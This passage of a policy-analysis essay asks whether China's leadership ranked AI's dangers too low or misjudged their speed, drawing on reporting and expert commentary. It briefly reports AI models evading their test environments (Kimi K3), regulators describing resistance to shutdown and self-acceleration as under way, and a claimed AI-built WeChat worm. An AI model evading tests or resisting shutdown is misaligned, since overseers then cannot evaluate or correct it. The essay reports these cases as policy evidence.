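There is some reason to think warnings reached senior officials by 2023. Sheehan points out that academics fill China's advisory bodies and have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, while company executives have less. In October 2023, the month Xi announced the Initiative, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined foreign scientists in a paper warning of large-scale loss of life and possible human extinction. They asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets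 on safety. According to Sheehan, officials made clearer statements after many of the country's best scientists had begun to warn of such dangers.

In 2018 the Politburo may have heard much less about the risks of AI than it has since. Gao Wen had not yet published his paper on catastrophic risk, and the first AI safety institutes abroad were not founded until 2023.

The leaders therefore did see some risk. Before about 2021, they may well have given little thought to losing control of advanced AI, but the public record can't establish that. If they did overlook it, so did most other governments.

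### Whether they ranked the dangers too low

Almost six and a half years passed between the Politburo's two study sessions on AI. The Politburo usually holds about eight study sessions a year, so it would have studied about fifty other subjects in between. This looks like neglect, and people who think the leaders were complacent can reasonably cite it.

But the number of sessions is a poor measure of concern about risk. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) dates the leadership's close attention to AI to 2017. Both sessions were mostly about growth, so another one in 2021 might have added only a sentence or two on danger. The leaders also raised AI's risks at other meetings in 2023 and 2024. The gap is more informative about the years after ChatGPT's release. The Politburo did not hold a session on AI for almost two and a half years, so its members evidently did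 not regard the new chatbots as an emergency.

The content of the texts and rules is better evidence. Xi devoted two sentences to risk in 2018, the 2023 rules exempted models that companies did not release, and China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes started without staff or a budget.

Sheehan also reports a party saying that scholars and policy advisers often use when they discuss AI: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Anyone who accepts this can put growth first and still claim to be protecting the country. He concluded in 2024 that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) similarly concluded that Chinese officials recognise the threat but want to catch up first.

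Singer and Sheehan argue that control and growth compete in Chinese AI policy, and that the balance shifts in cycles with how China sees its technological position and its economy. The government has more reason to favour growth when it feels behind, and more room to impose restrictions when it feels strong. This would explain changes in the ranking even if the leaders had learned nothing new about the danger. The firmer language of April 2025 may partly reflect the confidence that followed DeepSeek's success, and it could soften again if China's position worsened.

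The Korea Times, citing a Reuters report, says Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face these dangers, though he also acknowledged a need for balance. His doubt amounts to a defence of giving the dangers a low priority, because if he is right, Chinese officials had little reason to spend much on controlling dangerous models that no Chinese company could build.

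Some people in Chinese laboratories agree with him. Mint reports that for some engineers there the apocalypse feels like "a first-world problem", since their models trail American ones by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that people at American companies may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. However, she also argues, according to The Korea Times, that China is further along in building AI that improves itself than many in the West realise, partly because its researchers describe the work in different terms.

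Xu's argument has three weaknesses. American models can harm China whether or not Chinese companies can match them, as Chen Yixin argued in his article on AI risks. Some Chinese developers have also already had such problems. Kimi K3 evaded its test environment, and The Korea Times mentions a paper in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors call the behaviour of agents potentially "untrustworthy". And waiting to feel a risk is a poor policy when the first serious incident could do great damage. But Xu runs a company, and his remark doesn't show that the leadership reasons as he does.

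There is strong evidence that the leaders ranked AI's dangers below growth, at least until 2025. It is harder to say whether they ranked those dangers too low. In 2018 no AI system could plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, and a large safety programme would have had to prepare for machines that nobody had built. The criticism that the leaders underestimated the risks is fairer for the period after 2023, when Chinese scientists were publicly asking for such a programme. Even then, the leaders may have taken the warnings seriously and decided that dependence on American technology was the greater danger.

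### Whether they misjudged the kind of danger or its speed

AFP's report is the main evidence that events surprised Beijing. It gives the example of WeChat, the app most people in China use for messages and payments. A small team of programmers in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. The team said the worm could easily compromise millions of WeChat accounts if someone released it. AFP doesn't mention any independent test of the team's claims.

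If the claim is true, a handful of people abroad could threaten a service that much of Chinese society relies on. Rules about what a chatbot may tell its users would not stop them, but China's early AI regulations were mostly about such content. Officials turned to the security of agents only in May 2026. This gives some support to the view that the leaders had prepared for the wrong danger.

But hacking was a familiar danger that AI increased, and party texts had grouped AI with network data or cybersecurity since 2023. AFP's "until now" is also too strong for Chinese officials as a whole, because the standards committee had been writing about AI escaping control for two years. If the WeChat worm came to light only shortly before AFP's report in September, it cannot explain Xi's own change of language, because he had already spoken of loss of control in July.

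The evidence on how fast the leaders expected AI to advance is better, though most of it concerns advisers and regulators. In July 2024 Gao Wen still thought artificial general intelligence was far off, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen were urging that research shift towards safety immediately. At the time, Gao was the only scientist who had lectured to the Politburo at a study session on AI. If the leaders were still taking his advice, they had reason to think they had plenty of time.

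The regulators' wording changed within a year. The 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mint quotes, placed sudden leaps in AI's intelligence "in the future". A year later, the regulators described self-acceleration and resistance to shutdown as already under way. They had evidently seen developments that they had expected later or not at all. But they gave no date in 2025, so they made no forecast that could prove wrong.

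Trivium China read Xi's July 2026 speech to scientists as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That shift doesn't by itself show that he underestimated the risks earlier, because he could say the same thing if his earlier warning had come true. It would show that he misjudged how soon the trouble would come only if he had expected it much later, and in 2018 he didn't say when he expected it.

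Xi presents the change as a response to the technology. In *Full text* (Xi 2026), Xinhua's English version of the Shanghai speech, he says the world has entered "an unprecedented period of active innovation" in AI, and he gives the speed of that innovation as the reason for urgency about control. This explanation suits him because it makes the stronger warnings look timely rather than like a correction of an earlier misjudgment. It is also at least partly true. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that recent jumps in capability, incidents that served as "warning shots" and the growing automation of AI development had all made AI a higher priority for Beijing.

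Helen Toner said in DigiChina's 2025 forum that the party's message had hardly changed since 2018. If she is right, there was no reversal to suggest that the leaders had underestimated the risks earlier. But they may have failed to keep up, since they still described the technology in much the same way after it had been transformed. Toner commented before the 2026 speeches, in which the language on risk changed more.

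Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether the leaders underestimated the risks. Gao's 2021 paper looks far-sighted now that models have evaded their testers. If progress had stalled in 2022, it would look alarmist, and the Politburo's brief remarks on risk would look sensible. A fair judgment has to use only what a careful official could have known at the time. By that standard, the case against the leaders is weak for 2018 and stronger for 2024.

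The evidence best supports the view that the leaders saw the risks and ranked them low, but it doesn't establish that this was a mistake. There is moderate evidence that some advisers and regulators misjudged how fast AI would become dangerous, and only weak evidence that Xi did. The full text of his 2018 speech could change this assessment, because it might show which "potential risks" he had in mind and whether he thought they were years away.
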